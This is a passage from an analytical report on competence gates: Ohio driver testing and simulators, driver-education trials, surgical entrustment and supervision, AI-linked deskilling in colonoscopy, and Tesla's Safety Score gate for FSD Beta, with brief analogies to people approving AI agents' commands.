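Failure rates also predict crash rates poorly across age groups. Applicants aged 21 to 24 failed the test twice as often as 16-year-olds but crashed about as often afterward. Under the rules in force in 2018, applicants under 18 had to complete 24 hours of classes, eight hours of professional driving lessons and 50 hours of supervised practice, while older applicants had no such requirements. The youngest drivers also faced limits on night driving and passengers after they passed, so safer conditions partly explain their low crash rate.

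### A simulator at the licensing centre

An ordinary road test can't safely show how an applicant reacts when the car ahead brakes without warning. In July 2017, Ohio began trying out a simulator for this, a desktop computer with a steering wheel and pedals. Applicants drive a virtual route for about seven minutes, with school zones, pedestrians and cars that stop suddenly.

In *Simulator Pre-Screening of Underprepared Drivers Prior to Licensing On-Road Examination* (2020), Grethlein, Winston and colleagues tested whether simulator results could predict who would fail the road test that followed. Examiners never saw the simulator results, so the results couldn't influence their decisions. Among 4,308 applicants, 25.4 percent failed the road test. The two best-performing models classified 76 percent of applicants correctly, slightly more than the 74.6 percent that would have been correct if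 everyone had been predicted to pass.

The models flagged few applicants, including 10 and 16 percent of those who went on to fail. Of the applicants they flagged, 27 and 39 percent passed. A lower threshold would identify more failures but produce more false alarms. Across all thresholds, the models scored 0.66 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Grethlein and colleagues concluded that the simulator should not keep eligible applicants from taking the road test.

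That study used one test to predict another, whereas *Driving Skills at Licensure and Time to First Crash* (2023) linked simulator results to police-reported crashes among 16,914 new Ohio drivers under 25. Drivers whose simulator run showed no issues had a crash risk 10 percent below average. Those with major issues and dangerous behaviour had a risk 11 percent above average (interval 1 to 22 percent). Everyone in the sample had passed the road test on the same day as their simulator run, so the simulator revealed some differences in risk that passing the road test did not reveal.

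The differences are small, however. At Ohio's average of about 143 crashes per 1,000 drivers, the best group would have roughly 129 and the worst roughly 159. Drivers licensed at 18 had a risk 16 percent above average, higher than that of the worst simulator group. Flaura Winston, who co-wrote both simulator studies, has an ownership interest in the company that supplies the simulator, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where she works. The hospital presents the result as a way to direct training to the drivers who most need it. That use is more plausible than deciding who may drive, because a wrongly flagged driver loses only the time spent on extra lessons.

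### Does training make safer drivers?

Since the end of September 2025, Ohio has required driver education for everyone under 21 who wants a licence (WCPO, 2025). DeWine argued that 18- and 19-year-olds have more fatal crashes than younger teenagers and that many of them never had any training. But there are more 18- and 19-year-olds on the road, and no curfew applies to them, so they would probably have more fatal crashes even if training had no effect.

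Dong and colleagues found that Ohio drivers who completed the mandated training had about 70 percent lower odds of a severe crash in their first year, but the comparison can't show how much of that difference came from the training. Nearly everyone who completed it got a licence before 18 and then drove under the night and passenger limits. Families who pay for lessons may also differ from other families in ways that affect crash risk.

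The largest experiment that avoids this problem took place in DeKalb County, Georgia, around 1980, and the federal government spent more than $4 million on it. *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum* (Williams, Preusser and Ledingham, 2009) describes it in full. Specialists listed over 1,700 driving behaviours, had safety experts rate how much each mattered, and built a course of more than 70 hours around the important ones, with simulators, a closed track and night driving. Researchers then randomly assigned 16,338 students to that course, to a basic course of about 20 hours with one hour on the road, or to no formal training.

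Training did not reduce the share of students who crashed. *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (Roberts and Kwan, 2001) reports that 27.5 percent of students in the two trained groups combined crashed, compared with 26.7 percent in the untrained group, a difference that could be chance. More of the trained students got licences, 87 percent against 84.3 percent, and they got them sooner. Smaller trials in Australia and New Zealand found no benefit either. In the New Zealand trial, young men who took the course got their licences after an average of 111 days, compared with 300 days for those who didn't.

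Roberts and Kwan did not count better driving skill as a success in itself, because they could not be certain that it leads to fewer crashes. Anyone designing a competence gate has to address the same doubt, because a course can raise test scores without reducing harm.

The DeKalb results favour training more if one counts only the students who got a licence. Among them, trained drivers had fewer crashes in the first six months, but the advantage then disappeared. A 2011 reanalysis by Raymond Peck put the early reduction at 13.1 percent. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* cites that figure in arguing that states should look at training again. Since new drivers crash most in their first months, even a brief reduction would be worth having.

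Williams and colleagues reject comparisons of this kind. Random assignment made the three groups alike at the start, but students then chose when to get a licence, so the licensed drivers in the three groups were no longer comparable. Untrained students with licences also reported driving more. And the basic course did as well as the one more than three times as long, which is odd if the lessons were what helped. Given these objections, the 13.1 percent is better read as a reason for a new trial than as evidence of what training achieves. State auditors in Georgia have since found that the state's current teen programme wasn't producing safer drivers, according to Streetsblog USA's *Does Driver’s Ed Really Make Roads Safer?* (2025).

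A training requirement can also cut crashes by discouraging people from getting licences. In 1993 Louisiana began requiring a 26-hour course, costing several hundred dollars, for anyone who wanted a licence at 15. Williams and colleagues report that crashes per head among 15-year-olds fell by 11 to 20 percent because about a third fewer of them got licences, although crashes per licensed 15-year-old went up.

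Ohio's wider requirement could have a similar effect on poorer families. The eight hours of professional lessons cost $462 on average, according to *Urban-Rural and Poverty-Related Differences in Young Driver Licensing Pathways in Ohio* (Dong, Wu and Walshe, 2026). In urban areas, the share of young drivers who had completed the training was nearly 40 percentage points lower in high-poverty neighbourhoods than elsewhere. In rural areas, where people have few other ways to get around, the gap was 5 points. CHOP also reports that teenagers who live farther from a driving school are less likely to complete the course before getting a licence. Until 2025, teenagers could skip the course by waiting until 18 to get a licence. Now they must wait until 21 or pay for the course, though Ingles notes that Ohio is continuing its grants for low-income students.

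A randomised trial called DRIVER is under way in Pennsylvania, which doesn't require professional lessons. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan to assign 999 learners aged 16 and 17 to three equal groups. One group gets six hours with a professional instructor, another takes a two-hour online course in spotting hazards and keeping attention on the road, and the control group takes an online course on subjects such as car maintenance and seat belts. Enrolment began in August 2024, and the researchers expect to finish collecting the main data in December 2027.

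A smartphone app will record how far each person drives, which fills the most important gap in both DeKalb and the Ohio data. The main measure of crash risk is a proxy, hard braking per 100 miles in the first two months after licensing, because the trial is too small to rely on crashes. At the rate for Ohio's 16-year-olds, a group of 333 would have only about nine police-reported crashes in two months.

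The other main outcome is whether learners pass the state's driving test on their first attempt. Walshe and colleagues expect professional lessons to help most with passing, because instructors teach what the examiner checks, but they expect the online hazard course to reduce crash risk more.

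## Surgical training: autonomy granted by observed skill

Surgical training is one of the established systems closest to a true competence gate. Senior surgeons watch a resident (a doctor training to be a surgeon) operate for years and loosen their supervision as they see the resident's skill grow, while Ohio's examiners watch an applicant drive once, on a short route.

### Entrustment

Since July 2023, general surgery programmes in the United States have assessed residents through 18 entrustable professional activities, or EPAs. The American Board of Surgery, which certifies surgeons, defines an EPA as a directly observable unit of a physician's work. The supervisor decides how far to trust the resident with each one, which is a more practical question than how knowledgeable or dexterous the resident is.

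*Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* sets out the most common scale, which has five levels. The right-hand column below applies it to keyhole removal of a gallbladder, where the worst mistake is to cut the main bile duct instead of the small duct that leads to the gallbladder.

| Level | What the trainee may do | Gallbladder removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observe only | Watches the surgeon identify and cut the right duct |
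| 2 | Operate under direct, proactive supervision | Operates while the surgeon stands at the table and guides each step |
| 3 | Operate with a supervisor quickly available on request | Operates, and calls the surgeon over if the anatomy is unclear |
| 4 | Operate with supervision from a distance or afterwards | Operates alone and goes over the case with the surgeon later |
| 5 | Supervise more junior colleagues | Guides a newer resident through the operation |

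Trust depends on the type of surgery as well as the person, so the same resident may be at level 4 for gallbladder surgery and level 2 for bowel cancer surgery.

The American scheme uses four levels, and supervisors record their ratings in a free phone app, according to slides from the American Board of Surgery (2023). From 2029, residents must submit at least one short assessment of every EPA in each phase of care. In February 2027, the Board will start working out how many assessments and what levels of trust it might require from 2030. Until then, the national scheme collects ratings without a pass mark, and supervisors still decide on the day how much autonomy a resident gets.

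### Twenty surgeons on video

The best-known evidence that observed skill predicts harm comes from surgeons who had already finished training. For *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013) asked 20 weight-loss surgeons in Michigan for one video each of a keyhole gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons, who didn't know whose video they were watching, rated each video from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the ratings with the outcomes of 10,343 patients. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* summarises the results. The table adds two later studies of how widely such ratings apply.

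| Outcome | Highest-rated quarter | Lowest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Complications after gastric bypass | 5.2% | 14.5% |
| Deaths after gastric bypass | 0.05% | 0.26% |
| Length of gastric bypass | 98 minutes | 137 minutes |
| Complications after sleeve gastrectomy | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| Excess weight lost a year after gastric bypass | 67.2% | 68.5% |

Patients of surgeons rated in the bottom quarter had almost three times as many complications as patients of those in the top quarter. In Ohio, one failed road test was associated with 8 percent more crashes. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because comparing the best and worst quarters produces a bigger contrast than comparing people who differ by one failure. The death rates also rest on very few deaths. But a nearly threefold difference in complications is large for surgeons who had all completed residency, and it suggests that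 people of very unequal skill pass through that training.

A study that used a pass mark found a similar gap across 171 keyhole bowel operations. Surgeons' scores came from two videos. The review of video tools reports complications in 25 percent of patients whose surgeon had a failing average score and 8.7 percent of those whose surgeon had a passing one.

Watching the real task might predict harm better than a general test for several reasons. The raters saw the same operation that later went well or badly, on a real patient. A clumsy join in the bowel can leak, so poor technique can injure a patient directly, whereas a crash depends partly on other drivers and on how much someone drives. Complications are also common enough, and each surgeon operates often enough, for differences in skill to show up in complication rates.

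The same closeness to the task limits what a rating can predict. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* found that ratings on gastric bypass did not predict complications after sleeve gastrectomy, another weight-loss operation on the stomach. *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* found that patients of the top-rated surgeons had not lost more weight at one year than other patients, and their diabetes went away slightly less often. If skill at one stomach operation is a poor predictor of complications in another, an AI user's skill at supervising web development may be a poor predictor of how safely that person would let an agent work on a database.

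Practice may also explain part of the original result. The lowest-rated surgeons did about 53 gastric bypasses a year and the highest-rated about 157, according to *The Impact of Hospital Volume on Bariatric Surgery Safety*, so a count of operations might have predicted complications nearly as well as the videos did. The surgeons also chose their own videos, and the ratings had no consequences for them. If their permission to operate had depended on the rating, they would have had a strong incentive to submit their best work.

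### When the supervisor steps back

Hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs record whether the attending, the senior surgeon responsible for the patient, scrubbed in. An attending who has scrubbed in can take over at once, while one who hasn't may still be in the room giving advice.

Oliver, Kunac and colleagues (2022), in *Association between operative autonomy of surgical residents and patient outcomes*, started with 138,750 operations that residents performed without an attending scrubbed in. They matched these with operations of the same type, on similar patients, that attendings did alone or with a resident. Deaths within 30 days were about equally common (odds ratio 1.03 against attendings alone, confidence interval 0.95 to 1.12), and so were complications. The researchers concluded that giving residents more autonomy is both safe and needed.

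The comparison doesn't fully support this conclusion, because attendings chose which cases to stay unscrubbed for. They did so for simpler operations, and slightly more often for healthier patients, so the matching shows only that little would have changed if they had scrubbed in for cases they already thought safe. *Patient Surgical Outcomes When Surgery Residents Are the Primary Surgeon*, by Kashner, Greenberg and colleagues, used data from 862,425 operations to model what would have happened if attendings had stepped back from the other cases too. The model estimates two extra deaths per 1,000 patients, on top of the 14.5 that occurred, along with more complications and readmissions.

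The estimate for deaths is imprecise, with an interval from almost zero to 4.3. In urology, the model associates a scrubbed attending with more deaths, probably because attendings scrubbed in for patients who were sicker than the records show. Such bias would hide some of the benefit of supervision, so if attendings never scrubbed in, there could be more than two additional deaths per 1,000.

The two studies suggest that attendings were mostly good at choosing when to reduce supervision. They don't show how much this depended on judging the resident rather than the case. Veterans Affairs policy calls for attendings to consider the resident's demonstrated competence, the patient's condition and the complexity of the care. After Kashner and colleagues adjusted for the other factors, senior residents' patients died at about the same rate as junior residents' patients, which is some evidence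 against using seniority as a proxy for competence.

These data are also weak evidence about residents working alone, because the attending was still in the room for 91 percent of the operations without a scrubbed attending. A British study, *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* (Goh, Png and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. It compared 3,056 operations in which residents had no consultant (the British equivalent of an attending) in the theatre with 8,309 in which they did. Death rates were the same. Patients of the unsupervised residents needed 39 percent fewer repeat operations and had 58 percent less acute kidney injury, even after adjustment.

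The unsupervised residents had healthier patients, with 29 percent fit or only mildly ill, compared with 21 percent in the supervised group. Statistical adjustment evidently didn't remove this difference, because the unsupervised group had fewer kidney complications, and a consultant's absence doesn't protect the kidneys. The equal death rates therefore can't show that supervision was unnecessary.

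Residents are getting less independence. In the sample that Kashner and colleagues used, the share of residents' operations performed without an attending surgeon scrubbed in fell from 19 percent in 2005 to 10 percent in 2019. Deaths fell over the same period, but surgical educators worry that graduates now start independent practice without enough experience being in charge. This is the same lost-practice problem as in graduated driver licensing, except that an unready surgeon's mistakes harm patients.

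### Bias among raters

When supervisors judge how much autonomy a trainee should have, their prejudices and moods affect the decision. One attending may be stricter than another, and either may trust a man sooner than a woman, or a white resident sooner than a Black one, for the same work. *Research Agenda for Entrustable Professional Activities Among US Surgical Specialties* lists bias among five subjects that researchers still need to study. The list also includes patient outcomes, so Birkmeyer's result is not proof that EPA ratings predict harm.

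The usual reply is to collect many ratings, which removes much of the random error but not a bias that supervisors share. The American Board of Surgery, for example, wants entrustment to rest on frequent small assessments. Suppose a single rating is typically 0.8 points off on a five-point scale. If the errors are independent, the average of ten ratings will typically be off by 0.8/√10, or about 0.25 points. But if every supervisor also marks women 0.3 points too low, women's averages will still tend to be 0.3 points too low, however many ratings are collected.

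Hiding the trainee's identity is a better remedy for shared prejudice. This is easy in keyhole surgery, because the camera shows instruments and tissue rather than the surgeon. A hospital could have strangers rate the videos and compare their scores with those from supervisors who were in the room. If women or minority residents scored consistently lower with the supervisors than with the strangers, that would be good evidence of bias.

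Residents might also influence which operations are assessed. *Experience With EPAs During the Year of Progressive Engagement* (2025) describes a system in which both residents and faculty submit assessments. Once the ratings affect certification, residents will be tempted to request them only after operations that went well. Assessing every operation, or a random sample, would prevent this.

### Does competence last?

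Entrustment assumes that a doctor who has shown a skill keeps it. Evidence from colonoscopy raised the possibility that working with AI erodes it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible polyps on the screen. The software was on for some examinations and off for others, depending on the date. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

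In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without the software (145 of 648). The confidence interval for the six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

This was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed besides the software. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The doctors may have been seeing different patients or working faster, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which could be regression to the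 mean.

Another result makes it more plausible that the patients had changed. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a smaller share than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The statistical adjustment for age and sex makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

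A Norwegian follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss in polyp detection. It tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors' detection rate went from 28.3 percent before AI to 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. Less experienced doctors' rate went from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and 36.3 percent afterwards, but their final rate was no better than their first once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

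The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may be a lapse of attention that ends once doctors stop using the software. The Norwegian result could also hide a real decline, because the interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent. Pedersen and colleagues mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, but doctors may have been improving with practice over those years anyway.

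The European endoscopy society's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues) recommends that doctors have basic competence in ordinary endoscopy before they use AI, and that clinics monitor detection rates before, during and after its introduction. The first recommendation rests on expert opinion, and the Norwegian results favour a low threshold, because only the less experienced doctors, who had each done at least 100 colonoscopies, clearly gained from the software. Continued monitoring seems more important than the entry requirement, since a certificate earned before a doctor starts using AI doesn't measure how their skill changes afterwards.

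### What watching costs

*Elective Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy Performed by Residents* found that supervised residents took about 13 minutes longer to remove a gallbladder, with no more major complications. A resident who did 500 operations with that delay would add about 108 hours of operating-room time, or about $260,000 at an assumed $40 a minute. Most of this extra time comes from residents learning by doing. Rating them adds little, because the attending has to be there for the patient's sake anyway.

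Most people use AI agents with nobody supervising them. Having a senior engineer watch each new user for 20 hours at $100 an hour would cost $2,000 per person, more than eight years of a $20-a-month subscription. A company might pay that for staff who work on its critical systems, but no one would pay it for millions of ordinary users.

Software could observe users at much lower cost. An agent's logs already record what the user asked for, approved, refused and undid, and a model can rate a user's expertise from a transcript. But a log of approvals looks the same whether the user read each command carefully or not at all. Planted errors would show which users were reading. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands tested approvers on their real task, roughly as Birkmeyer assessed surgeons on real surgery. A vendor could occasionally insert a harmless imitation of a dangerous command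 and loosen the agent's permissions for users who keep catching it, although users might learn to spot the fakes.

The vendor would then have to check whether those users cause less harm. Birkmeyer and colleagues could do so with 20 surgeons because the surgeons' patients had at least 500 complications. If an agent did serious damage once in 10,000 sessions, a vendor would need about five million sessions to see as many accidents. The largest vendors have that much use, but a vendor may not be able to tell from its logs that a deleted file was the only copy. It would also need users to report the damage.

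## Tesla's Safety Score as a gate to Full Self-Driving

In September 2021, Tesla began deciding who could use its most advanced driver-assistance software based on a score that its cars calculated from how their owners drove. The software, Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, could steer, brake and make turns on city streets, but the driver had to watch the road and take over when it made a mistake. Because the cars did the scoring, Tesla could assess large numbers of drivers at almost no cost per person, unlike a hospital assessing its residents.

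### From a perfect score to no score

On 25 September 2021, owners who had paid up to $10,000 for Full Self-Driving began using a new button to request FSD Beta. Until then, only about 2,000 people had it, most of them Tesla employees or devoted owners, according to Carscoops. Jalopnik's *Tesla Is Now Ranking Drivers With A 'Safety Score'* quotes the terms, in which owners accepted that they had to stay alert with their hands on the wheel and that Tesla could revoke their access. Tesla then collected their past 30 days of driving data and scored their driving for at least another seven days.

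Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Beta 10.2 Release Date* (2021) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said drivers would probably need a Safety Score of 100 out of 100 for the first few days, "then 99, 98, etc." He planned to start with about 1,000 owners, then pause for several days to see how it went, according to SlashGear's *Elon Musk Reveals How Many "Perfect" Tesla Drivers Will Get Next FSD* (2021). Tesla then lowered the threshold in steps.

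| Date | Score required | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October 2021 | 100, over 100 miles | About 1,000 new drivers |
| June 2022 | 95, with some reports of 93 and 91 | 100,000 cars |
| September 2022 | 80, plus 100 miles on Autopilot | 160,000 owners |
| 24 November 2022 | None | Almost 400,000 cars within months |

Loveday took the June figures from owners' reports because Tesla had announced nothing official (*Tesla Finally Lowers FSD Beta Safety Score Requirement*, 2022). The September rule comes from Cihak's *Tesla is pushing FSD Beta automatically to owners who qualify*. In November, Musk opened the software to any North American buyer who requested it (Reuters, *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta now available to all in North America*, 2022).

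Tesla used the threshold largely to control how many cars had the software. Musk tied each expansion to how well the latest version was working, and a lower threshold could be reasonable if better software took less skill to supervise. But Tesla also had many customers who had paid for the software and couldn't use it. In October 2021 Musk told shareholders that he was considering a cutoff for buyers who scored below 60, according to Fortune (2021). Thirteen months later, Tesla gave access to buyers with any score.

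### How Tesla calculated the score

Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* gives the original formula. The first step estimates how many collisions a driver would have per million miles, which Tesla calls the predicted collision frequency (PCF):

PCF = 0.682854 × 1.014495^W × 1.127294^B × 1.019630^T × 1.001444^F × 1.317958^D

The second step converts that estimate into a score:

Score = 115.382324 − 22.526504 × PCF

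The five letters stand for what Tesla called safety factors. The last column below shows how many points each could take off a day's score if the other four were zero.

| Factor | What the car measured | Highest value counted | Most points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Forward collision warnings per 1,000 miles | 101.9 | 51 |
| B | Percentage of braking time spent braking hard | 7.4 | 22 |
| T | Percentage of turning time spent turning sharply | 17.1 | 6 |
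| F | Percentage of following time spent less than one second behind the next car, at 50 mph or more | 60 | 1.4 |
| D | Whether Autopilot shut off because the driver ignored its warnings | 1 | 4.9 |

Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. If it couldn't detect the driver's hands on the wheel, it gave three warnings and then shut off for the rest of the trip. This forced disengagement changes D from 0 to 1.

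If a driver has one forced disengagement on an otherwise perfect day, the predicted collision frequency rises from 0.683 to 0.683 × 1.318 = 0.900, and the day's score falls from 100 to 115.38 − 22.53 × 0.900 = 95.1. Tesla averaged the daily scores over up to 30 days, weighted by miles driven. If the driver drives the same distance every day and the other 29 days are perfect, the average falls by 4.9/30, or 0.16 points, to 99.84.

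A second forced disengagement on the same day wouldn't lower the score further, because D can't exceed 1. Under this formula, a driver who drove perfectly by hand but every day for a month ignored Autopilot's warnings until it shut off would score 95.1. That was high enough to meet the threshold for FSD Beta reported in June 2022.

One forward collision warning could lower the Safety Score more than a forced disengagement. On a day with 50 miles of driving, a single warning counts as 20 per 1,000 miles and takes off 5.1 points, even if another driver caused the danger.

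A score of 80 corresponds to 1.57 predicted collisions per million miles, 2.3 times the figure for a perfect score. According to *Safety Score Beta*, Tesla expected most drivers to score at least 80, so by September 2022 the score requirement excluded only a minority of drivers. Tesla fitted the score's formula to six billion miles of driving, but its explanation gives no margin of error for the predictions.

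### Chasing points

Within a day or two of the launch, owners were trading tips on social media. One wrote that he had reached 95 by running yellow lights, rolling through stop signs and "not braking for the cyclist who crossed against the red". Another said he was now "blazing through yellow". Jalopnik, which collected these posts, acknowledged that the writers might be joking. Teslarati described a driver who lost points for stopping at a yellow light, and another owner said other motorists had sworn at them.

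These are all anecdotes, and nobody seems to have counted how many owners drove more dangerously to raise their scores. autoevolution's *Consumer Reports Concludes Safety Score Beta Can Lead to Dangerous Driving* reports that the consumer organisation tried the score and feared it would encourage risky driving. The formula supports this judgement about incentives, because a driver who brakes hard for a child in the road loses points, while one who swerves or fails to brake may not.

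The formula also gave owners a reason to seek out easy miles. It counted collision warnings per 1,000 miles, so an owner who got one warning in the first 50 miles could halve the rate by driving another 50 on an empty road. The owner who wrote about the cyclist also said he drove around the block a few times before going home. Vice pointed out that insurers usually reward people for driving less, while Tesla's score was leading some owners to drive more. The original formula did not penalize speeding or driving late at night, when empty roads are easiest to find.

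Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objected to the name "Safety Score". Even if it was valid, he wrote, it was a risk score like those insurers use, based on correlation rather than causation. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, asked whether Tesla had consulted any human factors specialists, since misuse of such metrics is well documented. autoevolution reports both comments.

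Musk responded to doubts about the score by calling it "very much a beta calculation". He said Tesla would keep refining it until it was "an extremely good predictor of crash probability", according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Safety Score will eventually predict crash probability, CEO Elon Musk says*.

This answers only part of Koopman's objection. Correlation is enough to sort drivers who don't know how they are being judged. If hard brakers crash more often, an insurer can charge them more without knowing why. But Tesla published its formula and offered access to Full Self-Driving for a high score, so owners could stop braking hard without becoming any safer. More data from drivers who weren't trying to earn access would not solve this problem.

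Tesla fixed some of these problems in later versions of the score, which count speeding and late-night driving and exclude hard braking when the car detects a yellow light. Tesla now uses the score for feedback and insurance. The latest version, described in Tesla's *Safety Score*, gives every mile driven with FSD a score of 100, so someone who scores 80 when driving manually but uses FSD for half their miles gets an overall score of 90.

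### A driving test for a supervising job

Someone using FSD Beta had to watch the software drive, notice its mistakes and take over in time, but Tesla's Safety Score measured almost entirely how people drove without help. Except for forced disengagements, it didn't count events that happened while Autopilot was on or within three seconds after it switched off.

The two skills probably overlap. A patient, careful driver may also be a careful supervisor, and a driver who takes over suddenly needs to steer and brake well. *Tesla's FSD Safety Score Is Finding Out Who Will Tolerate FSD*, by Michael Barnard in CleanTechnica, argues that the score also selected people in easy surroundings who would put up with a slow, cautious car, while aggressive drivers like his younger self would have switched the software off within minutes. This is only his theory, but it gives Tesla a sensible reason to prefer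 high scorers even if they were no better at spotting errors.

From September 2022, Tesla required drivers to have completed 100 miles on Autopilot. This seems closer to what was needed, because drivers had to supervise the system. But mileage is a proxy for competence, and field studies suggest that people pay less attention as they gain experience with automation.

### Attention over four weeks

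The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to volunteers for a month and filmed them driving. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) covers ten volunteers who drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which controls speed and keeps the car centred in its lane. After a month, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These are the corrected figures from IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), which originally reported lower ones because of errors in coding the video.

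The same drivers were no more disengaged when they used only cruise control and steered themselves than when they drove manually. Inattention may therefore depend on how much of the driving the automation takes over, although ten people are too few to settle this.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) found a less uniform pattern among 29 Volvo drivers. Two groups grew more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, recruited from people who did a lot of highway driving, was highly distracted from the beginning. That group was distracted for more than 30 percent of the time it used Pilot Assist, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). Vigilance therefore doesn't always start high and then decline, so a probation period would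 not necessarily measure drivers at their most attentive.

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant study for Tesla's gate. It followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Their driving included 12,161 miles on Autopilot. All of them first had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road.

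| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Forced disengagements, all drivers | 9 | 1 |

The drivers learned how long they could ignore the car before its warnings became serious. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time they spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth, and the share they spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by 9 points. They also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended than they had before. The analysis covered only camera footage from around reminders, so attention during the rest of each trip could have changed differently.

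Forced disengagement was the only part of the Safety Score that measured supervision, and it improved while the drivers' attention got worse. A clean record on this measure therefore shows mainly that a driver has learned when to nudge the wheel. Ten of the 14 drivers had no forced disengagements. One had 12, but could still have scored about 98 under Tesla's formula by driving perfectly in manual mode and covering the same distance each day. The warnings did some good, since drivers had fewer long lapses, which are more dangerous than short ones.

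The steering sensor was a poor measure of attention. The driver already had a hand on the wheel for about half of the first-stage reminders that the researchers could code, and drivers sometimes silenced a reminder with a knee.

Refusals dropped after 50 prompts in Anthropic's test, which suggests that experienced supervisors of coding agents may lapse in a similar way. If so, a permission that people earn once and keep forever will be least reliable for those who have used it longest.

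Tesla also kept some check on drivers after admitting them. In October 2021, Drive Tesla Canada reported that the company would remove owners from the beta after repeated "strikeouts" for improper use. Such a rule is based on how people perform the task they have been given, which the entry score didn't measure, but it is only as reliable as the sensor used to detect improper use.

FSD now also uses a camera inside the car to watch the driver. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety case for European approval, reports that only 2.5 percent of 513 million lane changes came within seven seconds of a driver-monitoring warning. Tesla takes this as evidence that drivers are highly attentive, and it could be, since a camera is harder to fool than a steering sensor. But drivers studied by Mueller and colleagues had fewer serious warnings as their attention declined, so a low warning count needs an independent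 check.

### Crashes before and after the gate

Musk said in September 2021 that none of the roughly 2,000 early testers had been in an accident while using the software. For 2022, when the gate was in place for nearly eleven months, Tesla reported 0.31 accidents per million miles with FSD engaged off the highway, compared with an American average of 1.53 for all vehicles (The Driven's *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD* (2023)). InsideEVs reports that Tesla's figure for 2023, when there was no gate, was 0.21.

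Accidents per mile fell by about a third after November 2022. If the score had been keeping out the most dangerous users, one would expect a rise, other things being equal. But the software also changed, and perhaps the roads on which people used it did too, so the fall isn't good evidence that the gate was useless.

NHTSA, the national road-safety regulator, counted crashes rather than measuring crash rates. It identified 15 FSD Beta crashes in the period up to August 2022 and 60 in the following year, one of them fatal. The number of cars with the software also grew from 12,000 to almost 400,000 in about a year, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Involved In 736 Crashes And 17 Deaths*. Without the miles driven in each period, these counts can't show whether the average driver became more dangerous.

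Cummings thought wider access was a likely cause of the increase in crashes. She said in George Mason University's *Washington Post quotes Missy Cummings on Tesla's Autopilot* (2023) that it was reasonable to expect more accidents once "anybody and everybody can have it". She may be right about the total number of crashes, but admitting the same number of drivers by lottery would also have kept that total down.

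In February 2023, Tesla recalled FSD Beta because it could behave unsafely around intersections, according to NHTSA (2024). The fault was in the software, and an attentive driver could only limit the damage. NHTSA criticized driver supervision when it closed its investigation of Autopilot. Its *EA22002 Close Resume* found that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" didn't suit what Autopilot allowed drivers to do, and that foreseeable misuse had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. Autopilot never required a Safety Score, so these crashes show that poor supervision is dangerous, but not whether the score would have prevented any of them.

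While the gate was in force, Tesla released new software as it lowered the score threshold, so drivers with lower scores also started with later versions. People with high scores may have lived near easier roads. Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on, and Tesla concedes in its European safety case that its comparisons don't control for traffic, weather or time of day and are not causal estimates.

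Tesla could still test whether its Safety Score predicted how safely people used FSD. After November 2022, people who had scored 70 and people who had scored 95 were using the same software, so the company could compare their accidents per mile on FSD, on similar roads and at similar times. At the 2023 rate, a group would have about 21 accidents in 100 million miles, so two groups that each drove that far would be enough to detect a doubling of risk.

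## Options trading approval at retail brokers

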